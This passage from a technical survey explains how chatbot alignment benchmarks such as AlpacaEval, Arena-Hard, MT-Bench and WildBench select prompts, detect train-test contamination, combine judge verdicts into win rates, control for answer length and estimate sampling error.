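3. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt a score from 0 to 7, with one point for each of these qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application.
4. They discarded prompts that scored below 6 and topics with an average below 5, which left more than 500 topics.
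5. They chose 250 of these topics at random and took two prompts from each.

The result is 500 prompts. Scoring the whole pool with GPT-4 Turbo cost about $500. To check the scores, the researchers compared GPT-4 Turbo's labels for 200 prompts with the majority vote of three other language models and found 85.6% agreement. This agreement among models doesn't show that people would judge the prompts the same way.

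Arena-Hard's prompt filter strongly favors technical work. It gave high scores to topics like game development and mathematical proofs, and a low score to "Flirty Texting Strategies". Lin and colleagues found that coding and debugging make up more than 57% of the benchmark. A method that mainly improves everyday advice could easily appear ineffective on it.

Filtering for difficulty makes a test better at ranking models. Li, Chiang and colleagues applied the same steps to 150,000 queries from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for both. The ranking from the selected prompts correlated at 0.915 with Chatbot Arena's, versus 0.455 for the random prompts. However, the test involved finished models from different companies. Two alignment methods applied to the same pretrained model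 may differ mostly on ordinary requests, which the filter removes.

WildBench also takes its tasks from WildChat, but Lin and colleagues tried to keep the natural mix of tasks. From one million conversations, they removed very short or very long requests, conversations of more than five turns, toxic or non-English ones, and near-duplicates. They kept only the last conversation from each device so that no heavy user would dominate. They then had three language models rate the difficulty of each task and dropped those that all three rated easy. They sampled 1,500 of the remaining tasks in roughly the original proportions, and human reviewers cut these to 1,024.

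Benchmarks also differ in how they weight topics and tasks. Arena-Hard takes two prompts from each chosen topic, regardless of how many people asked about it, while WildBench includes more prompts for common kinds of task. This difference alone could lead the two benchmarks to rank a pair of methods differently.

The requests themselves also differ a lot, as these figures from Lin and colleagues show.

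| Test set | Tasks | Origin | Average request length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | Merged test sets | 165 |
| MT-Bench | 80, with two turns each | Written by researchers | 202 |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Chatbot Arena users | 406 |
| WildBench | 1,024 | WildChat users | 979 |

WildBench tasks can also include earlier turns of the conversation, which brings the average input to about 3,400 characters. AlpacaEval's prompts tend to be much simpler. They include "What is the capital of Australia?" and more than 20 requests for recipes. Only 6% are about coding and 3% about mathematics.

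### When several benchmarks agree

Gains on several benchmarks are weaker evidence than they seem when the benchmarks share prompts, yet papers often report each gain as if it were a separate confirmation. For example, a method might do well on AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and just-eval-instruct, but half of the prompts in just-eval-instruct come from the other two (62.5% if its safety prompts are excluded).

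Suppose the method's only advantage is 10 points on AlpacaEval's prompts. If just-eval-instruct also used win rates, and its AlpacaEval prompts were typical of the full set, the method would gain 4.2 points there. A reader would see improvements on two benchmarks, although both come from AlpacaEval's prompts.

Benchmarks can also draw on the same source without sharing a test set. Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, and Li, Chiang and colleagues validated it against Chatbot Arena's ranking. Part of the 98.6% correlation they report may exist because the same population of users supplied both the prompts and the ranking. Their WildChat experiment suggests this isn't the main reason, since prompts from a different chatbot's users also gave a high correlation.

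Benchmarks with different prompts can disagree. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly released versions of Llama 3 8B on Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The SFT model scored 26.4%, and all eight models with further preference optimization scored lower, between 7.7% and 22.4%. The same kind of training usually improves scores on AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. GPT-4.1 was not the original Arena-Hard judge, so the change of judge may explain part of the difference. Still, a paper that reported only AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench would have missed the lower Arena-Hard scores.

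### How test prompts get into training data

*Contamination* is the presence of test prompts, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. Here it can happen without dishonesty, because the same public collections are used for both training and testing. OpenAssistant, for example, is both a popular training set and a source of AlpacaFarm's test prompts. Test prompts can also enter training data through chat logs, when people try benchmark questions on a new chatbot and someone later publishes the conversations as training data.

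Running a benchmark on a model can leak the test set into the training data of later models. Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's newer models out of their tests on Super-NaturalInstructions, an older benchmark, because OpenAI had trained those models on recent user data, which probably already included the test set.

*Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for turning pretrained models into assistants, includes some of the most useful measurements of overlap. The Tulu 3 team compared public training datasets with the benchmarks it planned to use. These were the datasets with substantial AlpacaEval overlap:

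| Training dataset | Share of AlpacaEval that overlaps | Approximate number of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 46.5% | 374 |
| ShareGPT | 19.2% | 155 |
| OpenAssistant 2 (English) | 18.3% | 147 |

Nearly half of AlpacaEval overlaps with LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations from public chatbot demos, including Chatbot Arena. AlpacaEval also overlaps with OpenAssistant, and most of those matches are probably prompts that AlpacaFarm took from OpenAssistant.

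Overlap between training and test prompts matters for preference optimization because many researchers train on UltraFeedback, which includes ShareGPT prompts, and test on AlpacaEval. The Tulu 3 team used only a decontaminated part of UltraFeedback. It also removed the ShareGPT prompts, but did so because the users had never agreed to the release of their conversations. A model trained on the full dataset may be tested partly on familiar prompts.

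The percentages are shares of the test set, so they are a poor guide to how much of the training data is affected. A few hundred training examples can overlap with a large part of a small test set. Cleaning the safety dataset WildGuardMix, for example, removed only 1.1% of its examples, even though it overlapped with 39.7% of a set of prompts meant to trick models into breaking their rules.

We also can't tell from overlap alone how much a score has risen. Contamination probably helps less on a prompt like "write a short poem" than on a multiple-choice exam, because the poem has no single correct answer to memorize. But ShareGPT includes ChatGPT's answer along with each prompt, and a model that learned to reproduce it would have an advantage over one that had to write its own. This advantage partly cancels out when two methods train on the same contaminated data, but not when one method trains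 on it and the other, like URIAL, involves no training. Tulu 3 reports small drops in average performance after several rounds of decontamination, although some of the decline could come from losing useful training examples.

### What n-gram matching finds and misses

*Tulu 3* checks for overlap by comparing 8-grams, which are runs of eight consecutive tokens. It compares only the user turns of each conversation, since dataset builders often replace the answers. A token in a test prompt counts as matched if it lies inside an 8-gram that also appears in a given training example. If more than half of the prompt's tokens match the same training example, the prompt counts as overlapping. A training dataset counts as contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of any benchmark.

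For example, if each word counts as one token, the test prompt "Write a short poem about a dog who is afraid of thunder" has 12 tokens. A training prompt that begins the same way but ends in "who is lost at sea" is a different request, but it shares the first nine words. Those nine words contain two 8-grams, so 9 of the 12 test tokens match, and the method flags the test prompt at 75% overlap. The training prompt "Compose a brief poem about a dog that fears thunder" is the same request in other words, but the method misses it because the longest shared run, "poem about a dog", is only four words, which makes the overlap zero.

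Very short prompts cause a similar problem. The question about Australia's capital has about seven tokens, so it contains no 8-gram and the rule, applied literally, could never flag it.

The Tulu 3 team tried using embeddings to find paraphrases, because embeddings represent meaning instead of exact wording, but found it hard to distinguish a paraphrase from a prompt on a similar subject. N-grams were more useful and also caught math problems in which only the numbers had changed. *Optimsyn* (2026), which is about generating synthetic training data, used exact matching, 5-grams and embeddings together. On MedQA, a medical exam, exact matching gave a contamination score of 0 and embeddings gave 0.009. The difference could come from paraphrased test questions or from other questions about the same diseases.

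Overlap checks can also miss test entries because some tools save time by checking only some of the possible 8-grams. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a set of Arabic-centered models, reports that checking one 8-gram every 10 tokens, the tool's default, would have left 7.61% of the test entries at risk of going undetected. The researchers checked one every three tokens instead, which is certain to hit at least one of the three 8-grams in a 10-token passage.

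Recent measurements are mostly much lower than the LMSYS-Chat-1M figure. *FlexiSLM* (2026), a paper on a spoken-language model, compared the model's training data with a 636-prompt version of AlpacaEval and found exact matches for 8 prompts, or 1.26%. Approximate matching found 10 to 24. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) checked 12,999 training prompts against five benchmarks and removed 27. All 27 matched one of two creative or general writing benchmarks, and none matched IFEval or the second version of Arena-Hard. For inexact matches, its rule also required a shared detail such as a title or a name, so that two ordinary essay requests would not count as copies. These figures are reassuring about the particular training sets, but they are weak evidence about other datasets, and a stricter or looser rule would have changed them.

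For most commercial models, outsiders can't measure train-test overlap because they don't have the training data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) therefore argues that developers should publish the figures. Apple did so for 24 benchmarks, including IFEval, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, but it had filtered its training data against only 12 of them, which did not include these three.

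WildBench has some protection against overlap with training data because Lin and colleagues arranged with the WildChat team to keep the test tasks out of the public WildChat dataset. They also planned regular updates with new tasks and released two versions in the spring of 2024. However, these updates mean that scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

### Training for the test without copying it

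Training data can raise a benchmark score without containing any of the benchmark's prompts. When the Tulu 3 team removed WildChat from its SFT data and retrained its 8B model, the AlpacaEval 2.0 score fell from 12.4% to 7.5%, while the average over all benchmarks fell only from 60.1 to 58.9. WildChat wasn't among the datasets with substantial AlpacaEval overlap. Its real conversations probably taught the model to handle the kinds of requests in AlpacaEval. That would be a real improvement, but AlpacaEval makes it look especially large.

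The overlap is clearer for IFEval. The same team generated 29,980 training examples covering all 25 of IFEval's instruction types. Removing these and the team's other synthetic data of the same kind lowered the IFEval score from 72.8% to 53.6%. The prompts were new, but they trained exactly the skills that IFEval tests. A high score therefore shows that the model learned those 25 types, but not whether it can follow other precise instructions. The team added a separate test, IFEval-OOD, to check this.

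### Tuning on the test set

Test prompts influence results most slowly when researchers use them to choose settings. Every alignment method has settings, such as the learning rate, the length of training, and DPO's constant $\beta$. If researchers train ten versions, test all of them on AlpacaEval and report the best score, that score is biased even though no test prompt enters the training data, because the best version was probably also lucky. Suppose all ten have the same true win rate and each measurement has a standard error of 1.7 points, as in AlpacaFarm. If the errors were independent, the best score would be about 2.6 points too high on average. The real bias is usually smaller because all the versions answer the same prompts, but many published gains are also only a few points.

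Even the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples, is a setting in this sense. The Tulu 3 team trained its 70B SFT model with three seeds, got average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and kept the best model.

Unequal tuning is a bigger danger for comparisons between methods. Qu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO at five values of $\beta$ and measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an estimate of how often a model would win if both answers were equally long.

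| DPO's $\beta$ | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate | 19.2% | 10.4% | 8.7% | 8.3% | 6.6% |

The SFT model scored 6.8%, so DPO's improvement over it ranged from large to none. The paper's own method, LSC-DPO, adjusts $\beta$ during training and scored 22.7%, a reported gain of 3.5 points over DPO with $\beta$ at 0.01. Compared with DPO at 0.10, an ordinary value, the gain would have been 14 points. A new method's advantage therefore means little unless the older method was tuned with similar care.

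The remedy is a *development set*, a separate group of prompts for choosing settings, so that the test set is needed only at the end. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, used one for new variants of DPO and PPO that change how strongly the model learns from bad answers. They chose settings and stopping points by the win rate on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, without looking at AlpacaEval scores. They also reported results for the settings they had not chosen, which show that the gain doesn't depend on one particular choice of settings. On Llama 3 8B, the alternative versions of their DPO variant won between 69.5% and 77.5% of comparisons with the SFT model, while ordinary DPO won 67.1%.

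Qu and colleagues used part of Anthropic's helpful and harmless data in a similar way before their main AlpacaEval 2.0 test. This gave them a range of promising settings instead of a single one, so the separation between tuning and testing is less complete. They then tested the same models on MT-Bench with no further tuning, which makes that result somewhat cleaner.

A development set needs its own contamination check. ShareGPT, one of UltraFeedback's sources, overlaps with AlpacaEval, and AlpacaEval took some of its prompts from Anthropic's helpful data. A development set drawn from UltraFeedback or Anthropic's helpful data could therefore contain a few AlpacaEval prompts, or at least resemble part of AlpacaEval more closely than new users' requests would.

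*Tulu 3* applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. The team used one group of benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2.0 and IFEval, to make decisions during development, and kept a second group for the final models. It also removed every training dataset contaminated with the second group. A Tulu 3 model's AlpacaEval 2.0 score is therefore a development result, and HREF, a judged instruction-following benchmark in the second group, provides better evidence. The separation covers only the team's own models, and the team notes that it can't rule out that developers of closed models trained on either group.

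## From single judgments to a score: baselines, length control and sampling error

Once a judge has compared several hundred pairs of answers, the benchmark needs a rule for combining the verdicts into one score. The choice of rule can change which method ranks higher, even when the verdicts are the same.

### Win rates, marks and graded verdicts

For a test set of $N$ prompts, the win rate of a model $m$ against a baseline model $b$ is

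$$
W(m,b) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i
$$

where $f_i$ is the judge's preference for $m$'s answer to prompt $i$. In the simplest version, $f_i$ is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a tie. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses the judge's probability instead. If the judge gives $m$'s answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1 on four prompts, the win rate is 55%, whereas counting wins gives 75%.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues point out two convenient properties of the win rate $W$. A model compared with itself scores 50%, and swapping the model and the baseline turns $W$ into $100 - W$. They wanted any correction to keep both properties.

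MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has no baseline. GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average of 160 ratings, two for each of the 80 questions. Unlike a win rate, which depends mostly on how many answers improved, this average depends on how much each one improved. A rise from 8.1 to 8.2, for example, is 16 points in total, which could come from 16 answers that gained one point each or from two terrible answers that gained eight each.

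In Arena-Hard, the judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then compares the tested model's answer with the baseline's and picks one of five labels: much better, slightly better, about equal, slightly worse or much worse. It judges each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because judges tend to favor one position. This gives 1,000 verdicts on 500 prompts. A big loss lowers the score more than a small one.

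Giving strong verdicts extra weight can reverse a result. Suppose a "much better" or "much worse" verdict counts as three ordinary ones, and a method narrowly wins 60 prompts out of 100 but loses the other 40 badly. Its win rate is 60%, but its weighted score is 60 / (60 + 120), or 33%. Both figures are correct, but the weighted score is more relevant to a user who can tolerate slightly worse answers but not terrible ones.

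Li, Chiang and colleagues measured how often each benchmark separated two models, meaning that the 95% confidence intervals of their scores did not overlap. Among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs, AlpacaEval 2.0 with length control 83.2%, and MT-Bench only 22.6%. MT-Bench has far fewer questions, and its coarse marks probably also contribute to its low figure. Arena-Hard also agrees better with Chatbot Arena than AlpacaEval does, but the reason is less clear. Its builders credit their choice of prompts, but *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment* (2025) notes that the two benchmarks also use different kinds of verdict, so the prompts may not be the reason.

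### The Bradley-Terry model

Arena-Hard converts its verdicts into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which also underlies reward models. Here it gives each language model $i$ a single score $s_i$ and assumes that

$$
P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}
$$

The fitted scores are the ones that make the observed verdicts most likely. Equivalently, the assumption is that odds multiply. If A beats B 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1. If B also beats C 60% of the time, A should beat C with odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time.

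Arena, the organization behind Chatbot Arena, explained in April 2024 that Arena-Hard then converts each score back into a win rate against the baseline, an older version of GPT-4. If every comparison involves the same baseline and all verdicts have equal weight, the fitted difference $s_m - s_b$ is the logarithm of the model's odds of beating the baseline, so converting it back returns the original win rate. The Bradley-Terry model is more useful when models have faced different opponents, as in Chatbot Arena.

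It also underestimates how decisive votes between versions of one model are, which matters for comparing alignment methods. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. For versions of one model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times what the scores predicted, so a predicted 55% becomes about 57%, and a predicted 70% becomes 76%. They explain that near-copies share most of their features, so voters compare them on the few details that differ.

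Two alignment methods applied to one pretrained model also produce closely related models, so comparing them through a shared baseline may make them look more alike than a direct vote would. The size of this effect is uncertain, since it fell from 1.37 to 1.19 when Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins instead of dropping them. The votes also came from people, and a model judge may give different results.

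### Circular preferences

A fixed baseline saves money, but it ranks models reliably only if preferences are transitive. If A beats the baseline and the baseline beats B, then A should beat B. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used AlpacaEval's prompts to look for violations, which are cases where the judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

In tests on four groups of three models, GPT-4 Turbo as the judge produced a circle on 4.0% to 8.5% of prompts, depending on the group. The rate was highest in the group whose three models performed about equally, which is the usual situation when researchers compare alignment methods. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate was above 20% in every group. Circles arise partly because judges react to the order of the answers, but GPT-4 Turbo also produced some on prompts where the order made no difference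 to its choices.

Most of this inconsistency disappears when the judgments are averaged. When the judge was given each pair of answers in both orders, no three of the 20 models in the study beat one another in a circle on overall win rate. The win rates still weren't fully consistent. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 50% against each other, but GPT-4 Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time and GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time.

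Such small mismatches were enough to change the ranking. Xu, Ruis and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 lists. This figure exaggerates the instability, because a single swap between neighbors changes two ranks. Such swaps still matter for comparing alignment methods, because the two methods are often neighbors in the ranking and a swap reverses which one comes out ahead.

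An alternative is a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other and a Bradley-Terry model combines the results. With length control, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, a small gain for 190 pairings instead of 19. The researchers also propose a tournament that needs fewer pairings because it repeatedly matches a new model with opponents of similar strength. Adding a model to a list of 20 this way takes about five pairings.

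### Baselines that are too strong or too weak

A second problem, which would remain even if preferences were never circular, is that a much stronger baseline makes improvements harder to distinguish from random error. Suppose a new method beats plain SFT 60% of the time in direct comparison, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If the SFT model scores 50% against the baseline, Bradley-Terry predicts 60% for the new method, a gap of 10 points. Against a much stronger baseline, the SFT model might score only 2.6%, as Alpaca 7B does on AlpacaEval 2.0. Multiplying its odds by 1.5 then gives 3.9%, a gap of 1.3 points, or about ten prompts out of 805. The gap shrinks to an eighth of its former size, but random error shrinks only to about a third.

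Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, where "anchor" means the baseline. They had each of five judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version, about 866,000 comparisons in total. For each possible baseline, they then ranked the models using only the comparisons with that baseline and checked the result against the ranking from all the comparisons.

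These are four of the baselines, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The correlations are Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A prompt is informative about two models if the judge gives them different verdicts against the baseline.

| Baseline | Informative prompts | τ with the round-robin ranking | τ with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
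| o3 (the strongest model) | 45.5% | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| o3 Mini | 61.1% | 0.948 | 0.486 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8% | 0.957 | 0.514 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (a weak model) | 50.9% | 0.827 | 0.448 |

Of the 231 pairs among the 22 models, the ranking based on Gemma 3 27B put 5 in the wrong order, while the one based on o3 put 21 in the wrong order. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts couldn't show how the others compared. The same pattern appeared with 11 models on AlpacaEval's prompts, where two mid-ranking baselines reached 0.964. A preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, the kind of model that AlpacaEval 2.0 uses as its baseline, reached only 0.782, and the weak Falcon 40B reached 0.600.

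Researchers spend a lot of effort choosing a judge but usually reuse an existing baseline. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also compared the effects of these two choices. In full round-robins, the best and worst of the five judges differed by 0.18 in their correlation with Chatbot Arena. For a given judge, the best and worst baselines differed by 0.18 to 0.31. These ranges are approximate because the paper's summary and its list of individual baselines give somewhat different figures for some judges.

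Uninformative prompts also raise the number of prompts needed to detect a difference. If one model does better on 55% of the informative prompts, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 617 informative prompts to detect this with 80% probability. That means about 1,012 prompts in total with the best baseline and about 1,372 with o3, both more than the benchmark has. At 60%, the totals fall to 251 and 341. A test that also uses the size of each win needs fewer prompts, but still 930 for the 55% case with an average baseline.

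Whether a baseline is "mediocre" depends on the models being compared, so a good baseline for GPT-4-class models would be far too strong for fine-tuned 7B models. Ten prompts and a handful of models are enough to identify bad baselines. For a paper about one new alignment method, Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend skipping the outside baseline and comparing the new model directly with the existing method. With three methods, comparing all pairs takes three sets of judgments, the same number as comparing each method with an outside baseline. The main reason to report a win rate against GPT-4 Turbo is to place a model on the public leaderboard, rather than to compare alignment methods.

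### Length control

Both people and model judges tend to prefer longer answers, as AlpacaFarm's data showed. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues therefore asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They estimate this with a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win from a sum of terms:

$$
P(m \text{ wins on prompt } x) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\!\big(\Delta_x / S\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{\psi\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)
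$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The model term $\theta$ is the tested model's general advantage over the baseline. In the length term, $\Delta_x$ is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, $S$ is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the judge's choices. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so each extra sentence matters less than the one before. The instruction term accounts for the baseline being better at some prompts than others. In it, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of prompt $x$ relative to the baseline, and $\psi$ is how much that difficulty affects the tested model.

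Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues first estimate the $\gamma_x$ values from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change anyone else's score. Equal lengths mean $\Delta_x = 0$, and since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the length term disappears. The length-controlled win rate averages what is left:

$$
W_{\text{LC}}(m,b) = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{x} \sigma\big(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x\big)
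$$

For example, suppose the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 0.8, the instruction term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since $\tanh(1)$ is about 0.76, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The sum is 0.21, and $\sigma(0.21)$ is 55%. Without the length term, the sum is −0.4, and $\sigma(-0.4)$ is 40%. If this prompt is typical, the model's raw win rate is 55% and its length-controlled win rate is 40%, so controlling for length moves it from slightly better than the baseline to clearly worse.

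Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues tested the correction by prompting several models to answer as concisely as possible or in as much detail as possible.

| Model | Concise: raw → controlled | Standard: raw → controlled | Detailed: raw → controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

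One sentence in the prompt changed GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate by 41 points, more than almost any alignment method could. Length control reduced the difference to about 10 points. It removed almost all of the difference for Mixtral but left a 12-point range for Claude 2.1. Some of the remaining difference may be real, since a model told to be concise probably leaves out useful things.

Correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This is only moderate evidence on its own, because a bootstrap test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.07. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found a larger improvement, from 81.4% to 95.0%, with 20 models. However, they used a version of Chatbot Arena's ranking that already corrects for length and formatting, which favors a score that does the same.

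The models that lost the most places were mostly open models with preference training. One Mistral model, trained with DPO and sampled with best-of-16, wrote answers averaging 2,616 characters, against 2,049 for GPT-4 Turbo. Its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%, and it lost eight places. A version of GPT-4 whose answers averaged 1,140 characters rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. Papers that reported only raw AlpacaEval 2.0 scores may therefore have overstated how far preference optimization had closed the gap with commercial models.

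The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad answers down to a few characters and leave the good ones alone. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict a high win rate at equal length. When the researchers did this to GPT-4's answers, the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ brought it down to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate.

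### Whether longer answers deserve to win

Longer answers may really be better. If a training method teaches a model to explain its reasoning or cover a case the user forgot, its answers get longer because they improved. The regression can't separate this effect from padding. The 15 points it attributes to length in the worked example could come from padding, useful content or both.

There is good evidence that judges respond to more than length. *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-4 Turbo judge altered versions of its own answers to AlpacaEval's prompts. Answers copied out three times won only 12.7% of comparisons with the originals. Answers about as long as the originals but full of broad, unrelated details won 11.9%. But when asked for comprehensive answers, the model won 65.8%. Similarly, on Arena-Hard, telling Gemini 1.5 Flash to be "chatty"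 lengthened its answers from 729 to 808 tokens but lowered its score from 78.6% to 68.2%.

So the judge usually rewards added information and often punishes obvious filler. This only partly supports the objection, because Hu and colleagues measured information by how unpredictable the text was, and a confidently stated fabrication can be as unpredictable as a fact. Users also don't always want more detail. The raw win rate measures how often the judge preferred the answers a method actually produced, while the length-controlled win rate estimates how often it would have preferred them at equal length. If a method improves only the raw win rate, it can fairly be described as producing longer answers that the judge likes.

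The length-controlled estimate is also less certain for methods whose models nearly always write longer answers than the baseline. Few prompts then have two answers of equal length, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the length term.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues compared two simpler corrections. One averages the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. Its correlation with Chatbot Arena was 0.95, but cheating by cutting answers short added 40.8 points. The other divides the win rate by a function of the average length difference. It did surprisingly well, with a correlation of 0.96 and only 3.6 points gained by cheating. However, the result no longer works like a win rate, because swapping the two models doesn't generally give 100 minus the score.

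Hu and colleagues instead change the baseline's answers. They had GPT-4 Turbo write five sets of answers, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000 words, and they compare each tested answer with one from the same range. The judge then compares two real answers of similar length, without any regression. But two methods that write answers of different lengths are now compared with different baseline answers, some of which will be an odd length for the question. For example, an 800-word answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" is probably easy to beat.

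Arena-Hard's *style control* adds length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry model. Its length feature is the difference between two answers' lengths divided by their sum, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its raw score from 44.5% to 53.5%, but with style control the detailed version scored 39.8%, slightly below the standard version's 41.7%.

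Style control may overcorrect for formatting. Asking the same model to use as much markdown as possible (headings, bold text and lists) barely changed its raw score, but its controlled score was 34.9%, almost 7 points below the standard version's. Heavy formatting may have made the answers worse in ways that did not show up in the raw score. The correction, which uses one set of coefficients for all models, may also have subtracted more than the formatting had added.

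### Sampling error

Even an unbiased win rate would change with a different set of prompts. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test prompts as a random sample from a much larger collection that nobody sees. The *standard error* measures how far the score would typically move from one such sample to another. For win-or-lose verdicts with a win rate of $p$, written as a fraction, it is

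$$
\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}
$$

At 50% on 805 prompts, this is $\sqrt{0.25/805}$, or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from 46.5% to 53.5%. For the difference between two methods treated as independent, the squared errors add up:

$$
\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{1.76^2 + 1.76^2} \approx 2.5 \text{ points}
$$

The gap must therefore be about 1.96 × 2.5, or roughly 5 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With Arena-Hard's 500 prompts, it must be about 6 points. For a 2-point gap to be significant, a benchmark would need about 4,800 prompts. AlpacaEval 2.0's standard errors are somewhat smaller than this formula gives, because its scores are probabilities, which vary less than ones and zeros. For such scores, Miller's general formula divides the standard deviation of the individual scores by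 $\sqrt{N}$.

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent, but AlpacaEval has more than 20 recipe requests, and a model that is good at one is probably good at the others. Miller recommends *clustered* standard errors, which allow for related questions. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. The effect on AlpacaEval is presumably much smaller, since most of its prompts have little in common.

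Repeated judgments of the same answers cause a similar problem. Li, Chiang and colleagues calculate Arena-Hard's confidence intervals by *bootstrapping*. They draw verdicts at random with replacement, recompute the scores, and repeat this 100 times. For models scoring near 50%, the intervals extend about 2.5 points each way, whereas 500 independent win-or-lose verdicts would give about 4.4. Ties explain some of the difference. But judging each pair of answers in both orders reduces the judge's noise without adding new prompts, so a bootstrap that draws the 1,000 verdicts separately would give intervals that are too narrow.

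Errors of this kind seem common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Many papers report no standard errors, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for calculating them.

More data can make a biased score more misleading. In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated verdicts from judges of unequal reliability and fitted a Bradley-Terry model that treated all judges alike. As the number of verdicts grew, the model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less often because they shrank around the wrong values. Giving each judge its own reliability term fixed this in the simulation.

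### Pairing by prompt

Two methods tested on the same benchmark answer the same prompts, so treating their scores as independent wastes information. If a prompt is hard for both, it lowers both win rates and has little effect on the gap between them. A *paired* analysis therefore works with the difference on each prompt. Here is an imaginary result for methods A and B on 805 prompts:

| | B beats the baseline | B loses to the baseline |
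|---|---|---|
| **A beats the baseline** | 306 | 113 |
| **A loses to the baseline** | 81 | 305 |

Method A wins 419 times (52.0%) and B wins 387 times (48.1%), a gap of 4.0 points. Only the 194 prompts with different verdicts contribute to this gap. If $a$ is the share of prompts that only A wins and $c$ the share that only B wins, the paired standard error is

$$
\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{a + c - (a-c)^2}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.140 + 0.101 - 0.040^2}{805}} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}
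$$

For the same verdicts, the unpaired calculation gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% interval from −0.9 to 8.9, which includes zero. The paired interval runs from 0.6 to 7.4, so the result is significant only in the paired calculation.

Pairing helps more when the same prompts tend to be hard for both methods. In this example, the two methods' verdicts have a correlation of about 0.5, so pairing halves the variance. With no correlation, it would not reduce the variance. This is one reason a single error bar per model can't serve every comparison on a leaderboard, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains. Readers can't do the paired calculation from two win rates alone, so papers should publish the verdict on each prompt or at least the paired standard error.

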